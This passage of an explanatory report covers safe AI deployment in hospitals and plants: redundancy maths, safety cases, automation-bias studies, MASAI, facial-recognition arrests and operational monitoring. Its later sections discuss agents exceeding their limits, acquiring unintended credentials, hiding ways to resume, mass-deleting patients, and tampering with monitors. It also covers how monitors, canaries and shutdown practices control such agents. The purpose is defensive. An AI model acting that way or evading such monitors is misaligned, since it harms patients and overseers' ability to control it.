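Independence is a strong assumption, because two channels may share a camera, a power supply, a software update or the same gap in their training data. Suppose each channel fails in 1% of uses, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that disables both. Shared causes then make both channels fail in 0.1% of uses. Each channel also fails separately in 0.9% of uses. If these separate failures are independent, they coincide in 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.0081% of uses. The total is about 0.11%, almost eleven times the 0.01% expected if all failures were independent.

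With *s* as the share of failures that have a common cause, the formula is *sp* + [(1 − *s*)*p*]². It shows where an engineer's effort would do most good:

| Design | Each channel fails | Share with a common cause | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent channels | 1% | 0% | 0.010% |
| Some shared causes | 1% | 10% | 0.108% |
| The same, with better channels | 0.5% | 10% | 0.052% |
| The same, with fewer shared causes | 1% | 1% | 0.020% |

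Halving each channel's failure rate roughly halves the rate at which both fail together, while removing nine-tenths of the causes of failure they share cuts it by more than four-fifths. A simple controller with its own sensor is therefore usually a better backup for an AI system than a second AI model trained on the same data, even if the second model is more accurate.

Engineers can multiply the failure rates of two redundant channels only if the channels fail independently. Three hundred clean tests of each channel show that each fails less than about 1% of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives a joint failure rate below about 1 in 10,000, which would take 30,000 tests to show directly, but the 600 tests do not show that the channels are independent. Before the system goes into use, engineers cannot measure what fraction of failures the channels share, so they have to search for common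 causes one at a time, starting with the hazard analysis.

### Power, water and factories

Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes, such as the valves in a waterworks or the robots in a factory. The most detailed official advice on using AI in these systems is the voluntary *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA published in December 2025 with partners from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

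CISA and its partners advise operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job instead of AI. If AI is the best option, they recommend testing it on dedicated test equipment, then on a more realistic copy of the plant that includes real hardware, and only then on the live plant. Operators should check timing as well as accuracy, because a correct instruction that reaches a valve late can be as bad as a wrong one.

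The agencies advise plants to set operating thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people. They also want limits on AI that controls equipment without a person involved. Their firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, partly because the models can invent plausible but false readings. They also recommend sending data out of the plant's network to the AI system, so that the system doesn't need a permanent connection into the network.

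Staff who rely on AI may, over the years, lose the skill to run the plant by hand as a fallback, so the agencies recommend training them to check the AI against other sensors or their own senses. The agencies also advise operators to negotiate contracts that let them switch off AI features in equipment they buy, because without such a clause a plant might be unable to return fully to manual operation.

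The agencies offer very little evidence that these measures work. They give no trial results or incident figures, and their one worked assessment is of a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. BP and several security companies contributed to the guidance, so it probably reflects practical experience, but readers cannot check that experience.

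The generator example also shows how hard local testing can be. To show with 95% confidence that the system catches at least 90% of failures, the company would need to see it catch 29 in a row. A plant with ten generators that each fail once a decade would take 29 years to have that many failures. The company will have to use records from other plants and judge how far they apply to its own.

### The safety case

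By now the hospital has test logs, operating limits, a fallback and a list of worries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It forces its writers to say which piece of evidence supports which claim. A fragment for the triage tool might read:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 2.3 puts a result under the wrong patient's name in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scans at this hospital |
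| Argument | Silent running used the same scanners, patients and network as normal use, and the rule of three gives this bound after 30,000 clean scans |
| Evidence | A log of 30,000 scans in which clerks compared every name with the original order and found no mix-up |
| Doubt | The tool was still running version 2.2 for the first 4,000 scans |

Without those 4,000 scans, the bound is 3/26,000, or about 1 in 8,700, and the claim fails. The hospital can run another 4,000 scans, weaken the claim, or show that the update did not change the code that matches names. The last option adds a new claim, which needs its own evidence and can be doubted in turn.

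Critics object that safety cases invite one-sided argument, because a team whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, is one of these critics and would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway.

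Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lies in how people write them. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them but call them "risk cases", so that writers would start from the dangers. Salako and Muhammad mention a newer approach, Assurance 2.0, that requires writers to explicitly address "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. The row for doubts in the fragment above is a small example. Defenders also argue that a provider who only fills in a checklist can be just as biased, and gives outsiders no argument to challenge.

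The last reply seems right, but it depends on an outsider reading the case and having the time and access to challenge it. Requiring a list of doubts helps less if the provider writes the list, because the provider has little reason to include a doubt it can't answer. The 4,000 scans from the wrong version are easy to find only for someone who has the log and wants to look. A hospital could give the job of challenging the case to someone who does not report to the project's manager and has the authority to delay the launch.

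## Deciding what human reviewers can be relied on to catch

A safety case for the triage tool would almost certainly count the radiologist as a safeguard, because the radiologist still reads every scan. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists mandatory human oversight as one of the two most often proposed safeguards. But a reviewer can fail, just as a paging service can, and a hospital can measure how often that happens.

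Two rates matter. One is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches (*c*), and the other is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns (*f*). If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and every caught error is put right, the share of wrong answers after review is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose a reviewer catches half the errors and overturns 1% of the correct answers. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, review cuts the error rate to 10.8%. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the same reviewer cuts it only to 1.98%, so the hospital pays for a review that barely reduces errors.

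### What a reviewer needs

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite work arguing that a clinician's presence is not enough without the knowledge to judge, the mental room to think, the authority to decide and a real chance to intervene. For example, if the scheduling agent proposes to remove a patient who "no longer needs an appointment", the clerk who approves its proposals needs to see the referral letter, because the agent's own summary will support the proposal. The clerk must also know enough about cardiology referrals to understand the letter, and must be able to refuse without asking a manager.

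Time pressure can also make reviewers less accurate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong advice from AI software led them to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth when they were rushed.

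The hardest condition to meet is that errors have to be frequent enough to hold a reviewer's attention. The clerk checks 30 proposals a day, so if one in a thousand is wrong, a bad one arrives about every 33 working days. Making the AI more accurate makes this problem worse, because errors become even rarer. The operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 also had to watch for rare errors, and she was looking at her phone.

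### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
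| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the danger in a clinic, because nobody there would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, and because missing a cancer there has consequences. But they show that long experience only partly protects a reader.

Larger randomised studies have found smaller effects. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite one of 457 clinicians where systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing some of the clinicians image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly reduce this loss. An explanation helps only if it looks worse when the answer is wrong, which is often not the case.

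Training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. One group received model advice with deliberate errors in half of its cases. According to Sánchez, that group reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered advice. Because every participant was trained, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

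An AI system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez reports that ten breast-screening readers in the UK had a median sensitivity of 39% with AI software and 71% without it on cancers the software had missed. The test set was small and deliberately full of errors, but the result fits the danger that STPA identified in the triage tool's unflagged scans.

These problems also occur with human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

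The balance between errors corrected and errors introduced looks much better when the software is usually right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings of lung tissue. Readers corrected an earlier mistake in 477 of them and abandoned a correct diagnosis in 32. The software was wrong in only 120 readings, so the trial is better evidence of the benefits of good advice than of people's ability to catch bad advice. Field data on that ability are scarce. In the Kenyan clinics described earlier, 67 of 115 harmful recommendations reached the final notes, so clinicians kept out about 42%.

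### Whether people and AI do better together

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' *g* (the gap between two groups in standard deviations) of 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the people or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

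Much depends on who is better to begin with. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone beat the people, adding them made the result worse than the AI's (*g* = −0.54). One team in the analysis ran the same experiment on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

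Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Someone who is bad at spotting fake reviews, for example, can't tell which of the AI's verdicts to overturn. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference across the experiments.

Most of these experiments predate current language models, and some used students or online workers, but later medical studies show much the same pattern. In a trial with 50 physicians cited by Sánchez, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. However, physicians working with the AI had no automatic advantage over the AI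 alone.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions on their own, then showed them an AI assistant's answers and sources and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the assistant alone was about 87.5% accurate, so the physicians would have done better still by copying its answers. Similarly, in the lung trial, readers' final answers were right in about 91% of assisted readings, while the software was right in almost 98%.

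This evidence is not enough to conclude that hospitals should remove the reviewer. Exam questions and prepared cases favor software because they contain all the relevant information and have a known answer. They leave out cases where a patient mentions something important only when leaving. Average accuracy also doesn't account for the severity of errors. A reviewer who introduces ten trivial mistakes and stops one fatal one lowers the accuracy score but may do more good than harm.

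### Skill after the AI is switched off

A reviewer's skill can also change through working with the AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study from four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight polyps during colonoscopy. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. All 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

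This suggests that the doctors had come to rely on the highlights, but the study did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period. Zhou points out that the groups differed, for instance in the share of women, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the detection rate with the software switched on was 25.3%, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. Either the software was not helping enough to make up for lost skill, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

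A Norwegian trial tested the question more directly. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
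|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's skill had changed significantly once the software was removed. For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before (95% interval). In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma were between 11% and 47% lower. The measures differ, but the two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, since a fall of 11% to 24% would fit both. The software also made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they were using it, and people are unlikely to lose a skill by using a tool they don't rely on.

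Even a modest loss of skill matters for a hospital whose fallback is working by hand. The hospital could schedule regular sessions without the AI and track the results, which would preserve the skill and show whether it was slipping.

### MASAI

In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person's decision was final. Only three experiments divided the work between them in advance. The largest test of a planned division is MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening with 105,934 women.

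In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes an alternative in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Readers could see the score from the start, but they first looked at the images without the software's marks. If the score was 8 or higher, they then looked at the images with the marks. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. For the 1% of examinations that the software rated riskiest, readers were told to call the woman back unless the alarm was obviously false.

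*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

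| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found more cancers without raising more false alarms. The ratio of interval cancer rates between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The investigators had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers, so the trial shows that the new arrangement is not unacceptably worse on this measure, but doesn't show that it is better.

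The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers and prevented perhaps 11 from appearing later. Some of the others would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused illness, so those women would have been treated unnecessarily. Sánchez notes that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

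The trial tested the whole arrangement at once, so it can't show how much the scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the riskiest 1% each contributed. It used one product, one make of mammography machine and one reading centre. Still, it is by far the strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together in a high-risk setting. Its design concentrates human attention on the 10% of examinations that contain most of the cancers.

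### Facial recognition and evidence that isn't independent

Facial-recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database and returns the most similar faces. If the culprit is not in the database, the software still returns the people who look most like the culprit, and all of them are innocent.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had compared a frame of security video with a photo database and suggested an old driving-licence picture of him. The police report on the match carried a warning that it was only an investigative lead. An investigator then put the picture in a photo lineup. The person who picked out Williams was a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same video, so the lineup only appeared to provide separate evidence. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

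Three years later, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. This time the victim, who had witnessed the crime, picked her photo from the lineup. That was hardly a better check, because the software had selected Woodruff for her resemblance to the suspect, and witnesses tend to pick someone who looks like the suspect. The detective, the witness and any judge who signed a warrant could all agree without adding any independent evidence to the original match.

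Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 and adopted new rules. Police may not arrest anyone based solely on a facial-recognition result, or on a lineup that directly follows one. Before holding a lineup, they need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime, such as phone records placing them at the scene. The department also agreed to train officers in the technology's weaknesses, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit past cases in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

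These rules are stronger than the warning on Williams's report because they specify what evidence the reviewer must have before proceeding. They will stall some investigations in which the match was right. An officer could also count a similar build or haircut as "independent" evidence, even though it comes from the same video. There are too few known wrongful arrests to show whether the rules have reduced them.

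### Four ways to arrange a review

The scheduling agent makes 200 changes a day. The estimates below assume a reviewer takes two minutes to check a change and five to work one out from scratch.

| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Visible errors, before they take effect | Plausible errors, and rare ones after a long run of good proposals | 6 hours 40 minutes |
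| Review a sample of ten | Errors that keep recurring | Most single errors, and harm already done | 20 minutes |
| Intervene when an alarm sounds | Whatever the alarm can detect | Everything else | Little, but someone must be free to respond |
| Decide before seeing the AI's answer | Errors the reviewer would not have made alone | Cases that are hard for both, and persuasive wrong answers | 16 hours 40 minutes, plus comparing answers |

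Sampling can take weeks to reveal an error. If 1% of changes are wrong, a clerk who checks ten a day needs 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, and by then the agent has made about 60 of them. That delay may be acceptable for routine bookings, which staff can correct, but not for removals from the waiting list. An alarm takes the least staff time, but it only works if it doesn't sound so often that staff ignore it.

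Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's answer have an opinion to defend. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases. They held firm less often when the advice looked convincing. When none of the assistant's sources seemed to support its wrong answer, physicians kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, but when one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and no group saw the advice first, so the study can't show how much deciding first helped. Having reviewers decide first makes most sense where two people already do the same work. A hospital with two readers per scan, for example, could show the AI's answer only to the second.

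A hospital can test any review arrangement by planting known errors, as airport security services do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If the clerk catches 15 of 20 planted bad proposals, the best estimate of the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 91%. Planting errors also makes them more frequent, which should help keep the clerk attentive. The booking system has to cancel any planted proposal that the clerk approves, and the hospital should tell staff that it runs such tests, or they will reasonably see them as traps.

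### Laws that require human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each output.

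The case for such a law is strongest where the AI is likely to meet conditions that nobody tested. A person may notice that a ward has flooded or that every patient on a list has the same birthday. Without a legal duty, some providers would sell systems that staff can't overrule. Human review also gives affected people someone to appeal to. Evidence from Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that keeping people involved improves the result where they are better than the AI at the task.

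Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known case against relying on human oversight. He argues that people mostly can't do what oversight laws expect of them, and that the laws therefore give faulty systems a legitimacy they have not earned. A regulator may accept a poor system because a person is watching it, even though that person catches few of its errors. The reviewer can then be blamed for a failure they had little chance of preventing. Human review also has a drawback when the AI is good. Sánchez cites a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which software screened for eye disease with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, without a specialist checking its readings. Requiring a specialist to confirm each result would remove much of the benefit in places that have no specialists.

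Green's objection applies mainly to the belief that a person who can stop a system will notice when to do so. It applies less to the power to stop the system, which Article 14 secures and which is easy to provide. Article 14 mentions automation bias but does not set the share of errors that reviewers must catch or require anyone to measure it. If nobody examines what Article 14 means by "effectively", a hospital can comply with a radiologist who has 40 seconds per scan.

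The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes some police uses of facial recognition. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But if both compare the same two photographs, they are likely to make the same mistake, as the contractor in Detroit did. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider the requirement disproportionate.

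## Detecting failures in operation and stopping the system

Officers who confirm face matches and clerks who approve bookings see one case at a time. If a fault makes the software wrong slightly more often, each reviewer may mistake the extra errors for ordinary ones. Someone therefore has to monitor the whole system while it is in use and be able to stop it.

### What staff can watch

A hospital can watch five things, which reveal different failures at very different speeds. The delays below are rough estimates.

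| What staff watch | Failures it can show | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as scans and laboratory results | Broken links, missing data, a change in the patients | Minutes for a broken link, weeks for a gradual change | Whether the output is wrong |
| Outputs, such as the number of alerts | Outages, sudden changes after an update | Minutes to days | Errors that leave the totals unchanged |
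| Outcomes, such as later diagnoses | Wrong predictions, falling accuracy | Hours to years | Cases where treatment changed the outcome |
| Complaints from staff and patients | Nonsensical answers, harm that no log records | Minutes to months | Errors that nobody notices or reports |
| An agent's actions | Steps outside its task | Seconds, if software checks each action | Harm from actions that look normal |

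Counting pages would eventually have revealed that the deterioration alert had stopped paging staff overnight. If a working alert pages staff once an hour on average, at random times, it sends no pages in a six-hour period only about 0.25% of the time (e⁻⁶), so six hours without a page is a good reason to call the supplier. On a small ward that averages one page every six hours, the same silence occurs 37% of the time even when the alert is working. A quicker check is to feed the alert a fictional deteriorating patient every ten minutes and sound an alarm if no page arrives. This tests whether the alert can page staff, but not whether it recognises deterioration in real patients.

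Accuracy takes longer to check because staff have to wait for outcomes. A radiologist's reading may show within an hour whether the triage tool missed a blocked artery, but MASAI's investigators had to wait two years to count interval cancers. The hospital also needs enough cases to detect a change. If a change in the patient population reduced the share of a sepsis model's alerts that are correct from 12% to 8%, the hospital would need the outcomes of about 470 alerts to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a standard statistical test. At ten alerts a day, it would take 47 days to accumulate that many.

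Drift monitoring checks for changes in a model's inputs, so it can detect a problem before outcomes are known. In 2024, Ali Kore and colleagues tested three drift detectors on chest X-rays, including some from the arrival of COVID-19. They found that tracking accuracy alone detected changes in the data poorly, and that detection depended heavily on the number of scans. In 2025, Vallijah Subasri and colleagues used records from seven Toronto hospitals and reported that retraining a model when a monitor detected drift improved its predictions during the pandemic. Both studies used past data, so neither can show whether patients do better when a hospital monitors for drift.

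Some harms appear only in complaints. If the scheduling agent never contacts a patient, its log has no record of that patient. Sidhu and colleagues point out that providers and deployers may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects and may depend entirely on reports from the people affected.

### How often people notice first

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best figures on what automated monitors miss. It covers incidents in Microsoft's cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024, counting faults such as slow replies, failed deployments and bad output, whether or not anyone was harmed.

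| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among incidents that people reported | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to limit the damage (arbitrary units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Many of the AI services were new, and 45.9% were still in development or preview. Engineers had also adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. Such monitors detect when a service is slow or down, but not when a model returns nonsense on time, and users often noticed bad output first. In the AI services, reports from people were also less likely to be false alarms than alerts from monitors, so a hospital has good reason to take a nurse's complaint seriously even if the monitors show no fault.

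Engineers still dealt with incidents faster when a monitor had detected them, partly because the alarm often named the failing service and linked to a troubleshooting guide. About 91% of these incidents reached the right team at the first attempt. A hospital could get some of the same benefit by giving staff one number to call and a short form for recording the time, the ward and the software version.

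The 38.3% covers only incidents that somebody detected, so it can't show how many went unnoticed. All the data come from one company and end in early 2024, and the company's monitors may have improved since.

### A million actions a day

An agent's actions are the easiest thing to check quickly, but monitoring them can produce more alarms than staff can handle. Suppose a provider runs agents for many hospitals, and the agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 106 would be real. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 42 people working full eight-hour shifts every day.

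As with the sepsis alerts, most alarms are false mainly because real cases are so rare. The provider could respond in several ways:

- **Stricter threshold:** The monitor flags only 0.1% of harmless actions, but catches 70% of harmful ones.
- **Second check:** Another monitor examines each alarm, and keeps 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones.
- **Narrower trigger:** The original monitor watches only the 20,000 actions a day that delete something or send it outside the hospital. These include 80 of the 100 harmful actions.

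With these invented rates, the results are:

| Arrangement | Alarms a day | Share that are real | Harmful actions missed | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10,094 | 0.9% | 5 | 336 hours |
| Stricter threshold | 1,070 | 6.5% | 30 | 36 hours |
| Second check | 285 | 30% | 14 | 10 hours |
| Narrower trigger | 275 | 28% | 24 | 9 hours |
| Narrower trigger and second check | 72 | 94% | 32 | 2 hours |

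The second check works this well only if it doesn't repeat the first monitor's mistakes. If it kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 2%, staff would face about 2,085 alarms a day, and 4% of them would be real. The narrower trigger misses more of the harmful actions, but 20 of the 24 it misses are of kinds the provider chose not to watch. If these are bookings that a clerk can correct, missing them may be acceptable.

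A canary is an even narrower trigger, such as a fictional patient record that no legitimate task requires, so almost any attempt to open it deserves attention. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend canaries for detecting agents that exceed their limits, and canaries can also reveal intruders. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Ireland's cybersecurity centre expects current AI attack tools to set off such traps because the tools favour speed over stealth.

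The share of alarms that are real should also determine what an alarm does. If every alarm from the single monitor shut the agents down, they would stop every nine seconds. Holding a flagged message for ten minutes does little harm even if 99% of those held are benign, but shutting down a hospital's agent requires a more reliable signal.

### The ten practices

The voluntary guidance on control incidents that the three US agencies published on 16 October 2026 contains ten practices. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and add only that they may also apply to deployers. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises all ten:

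| Stage | Practices | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Restrict what agents can reach, define levels of severity, hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring<br>4. Checking and securing the monitors | Watch the model, the software around it, the computer and the network; keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence<br>6. Shutdown | Keep time-stamped records, stop the agent, pause similar agents |
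| Recover | 7. Checks before restarting | Rebuild from trusted copies, test the controls |
| Report | 8. Affected parties<br>9. Government<br>10. The public | Warn those whose systems the agent compromised, share lessons |

Some of the advice applies only to developers, such as designing recovery so that further training doesn't reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident. A hospital can still follow the same sequence for both the deterioration alert and the scheduling agent.

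Practices for detecting AI failures and stopping the system build on established methods for responding to cyberattacks, but those methods don't fully fit AI. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) presents findings from a May 2026 meeting with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov reports that participants were concerned that ordinary monitoring of networks, computers and accounts may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. For instance, an agent using its own valid login may look like any other user.

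A system can do harm while it is technically secure, and automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. For these reasons, existing response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI, according to the workshop report covered in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guidance and may add a part on misuse and malfunction, but it has set no deadline.

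### Deciding how serious it is

NIST and its partners want organisations to set severity levels in advance, but leave a common scoring system to future work. For the scheduling agent, a hospital might write:

| Severity | Example | First response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One patient gets an unsuitable slot | Correct it and check similar bookings that day | Any clerk |
| Medium | Wrong bookings keep appearing, or the agent tries to do something outside its task | Pause that type of action | The booking manager |
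| High | Patients lose appointments, records leak, or the monitor stops working | Stop the agent and cancel its credentials | Any member of staff, or software |

The monitor belongs in the last row because staff can't tell what the agent is doing without it. The ten practices likewise call for a shutdown policy for monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

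Deciding in advance who can stop the agent saves time. Security researcher Florian Roth, quoted by Help Net Security, says an alert can arrive in seconds but the decision to take a system offline can still take an hour. Suppose the scheduling agent still has the booking manager's login and removes one patient from the waiting list every second. During an hour of discussion, it would remove 3,600 of the 4,000 patients. If software suspended the agent after 20 removals in an hour, clerks would have 20 patients to restore. The hospital would have to accept that this limit would occasionally suspend the agent during a legitimate clean-up of the list.

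Saul (2026), who runs incident response for customers of Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to draw up a decision tree before an incident. It should record what they can isolate without breaking the service, and the consequences of doing nothing.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping an AI system can itself hurt people. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and driverless Waymo cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo said its cars had been sending requests for remote staff to confirm how to proceed at dark junctions, and that a surge of requests had caused delays. Dozens of cars waiting for confirmation can block an ambulance, even if waiting may be sensible for a single car.

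If nurses have come to rely on a deterioration alert, switching it off leaves patients unwatched. Nurses might instead check every patient at the bedside every two hours. On a ward with 30 patients, at five minutes each, that is 150 minutes of work every 120 minutes, which is more than one nurse can do. The hospital therefore has to decide beforehand where the extra nurses will come from, or which patients it will check less often, because a shutdown without that plan could be more dangerous than the fault.

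Leaving a faulty alert on can be better than turning it off. If an update makes the alert miss a fifth of deteriorating patients, it still finds the rest, and nurses who know about the fault can stop assuming that patients without an alert are stable. An alert that names the wrong patient is worse, because it may draw staff away from the one who needs them.

Going back to the previous version may avoid the choice. Chen and colleagues found that Microsoft's engineers dealt with 15.2% of serious AI incidents this way, twice as many as they resolved by changing code. The hospital has to keep the old version ready and check that undoing the update will not reopen a security hole.

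An AI system can also become unavailable without its operator deciding to stop it. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that an attacker can lock out legitimate users by using up an organisation's quota of AI processing, and that CISA and four allied agencies advise operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual fallbacks ready. A hospital can test its fallback by switching off an AI alert for an hour on a planned day, with extra staff present. Managers may resist because the test costs money and carries a small risk, but the first real outage may come at night, when fewer staff are on duty.

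### Access, evidence and warnings

Stopping an agent's current task may leave its access intact. The agencies advise organisations to revoke every credential the agent obtained, including any it was never meant to have, and to close off any way it could resume, such as through hidden code. Staff should also check similar agents. If forty hospitals run the same scheduling agent, the provider may have to pause it at all of them, even if only one has noticed a problem.

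Staff should save the agent's logs, software version and settings before wiping or rebuilding its computer, unless waiting would prolong the harm. Without the logs, they may never find out what the agent did, and they can't count on reproducing the incident because AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions. The records may contain patients' details, so the hospital also has to restrict who can read the copies.

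Some of the evidence may belong to the provider. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants wanted contracts to cover access to records and notice of incidents. The hospital can also check logs from the systems the agent acted on. An executive of Mitiga, a security company, argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices neglect this layer of accounts and access keys, even though it provides evidence not written by the agent. He has a commercial interest in such monitoring, but his point is sound because the booking system's log would show each removal regardless of what the agent reported.

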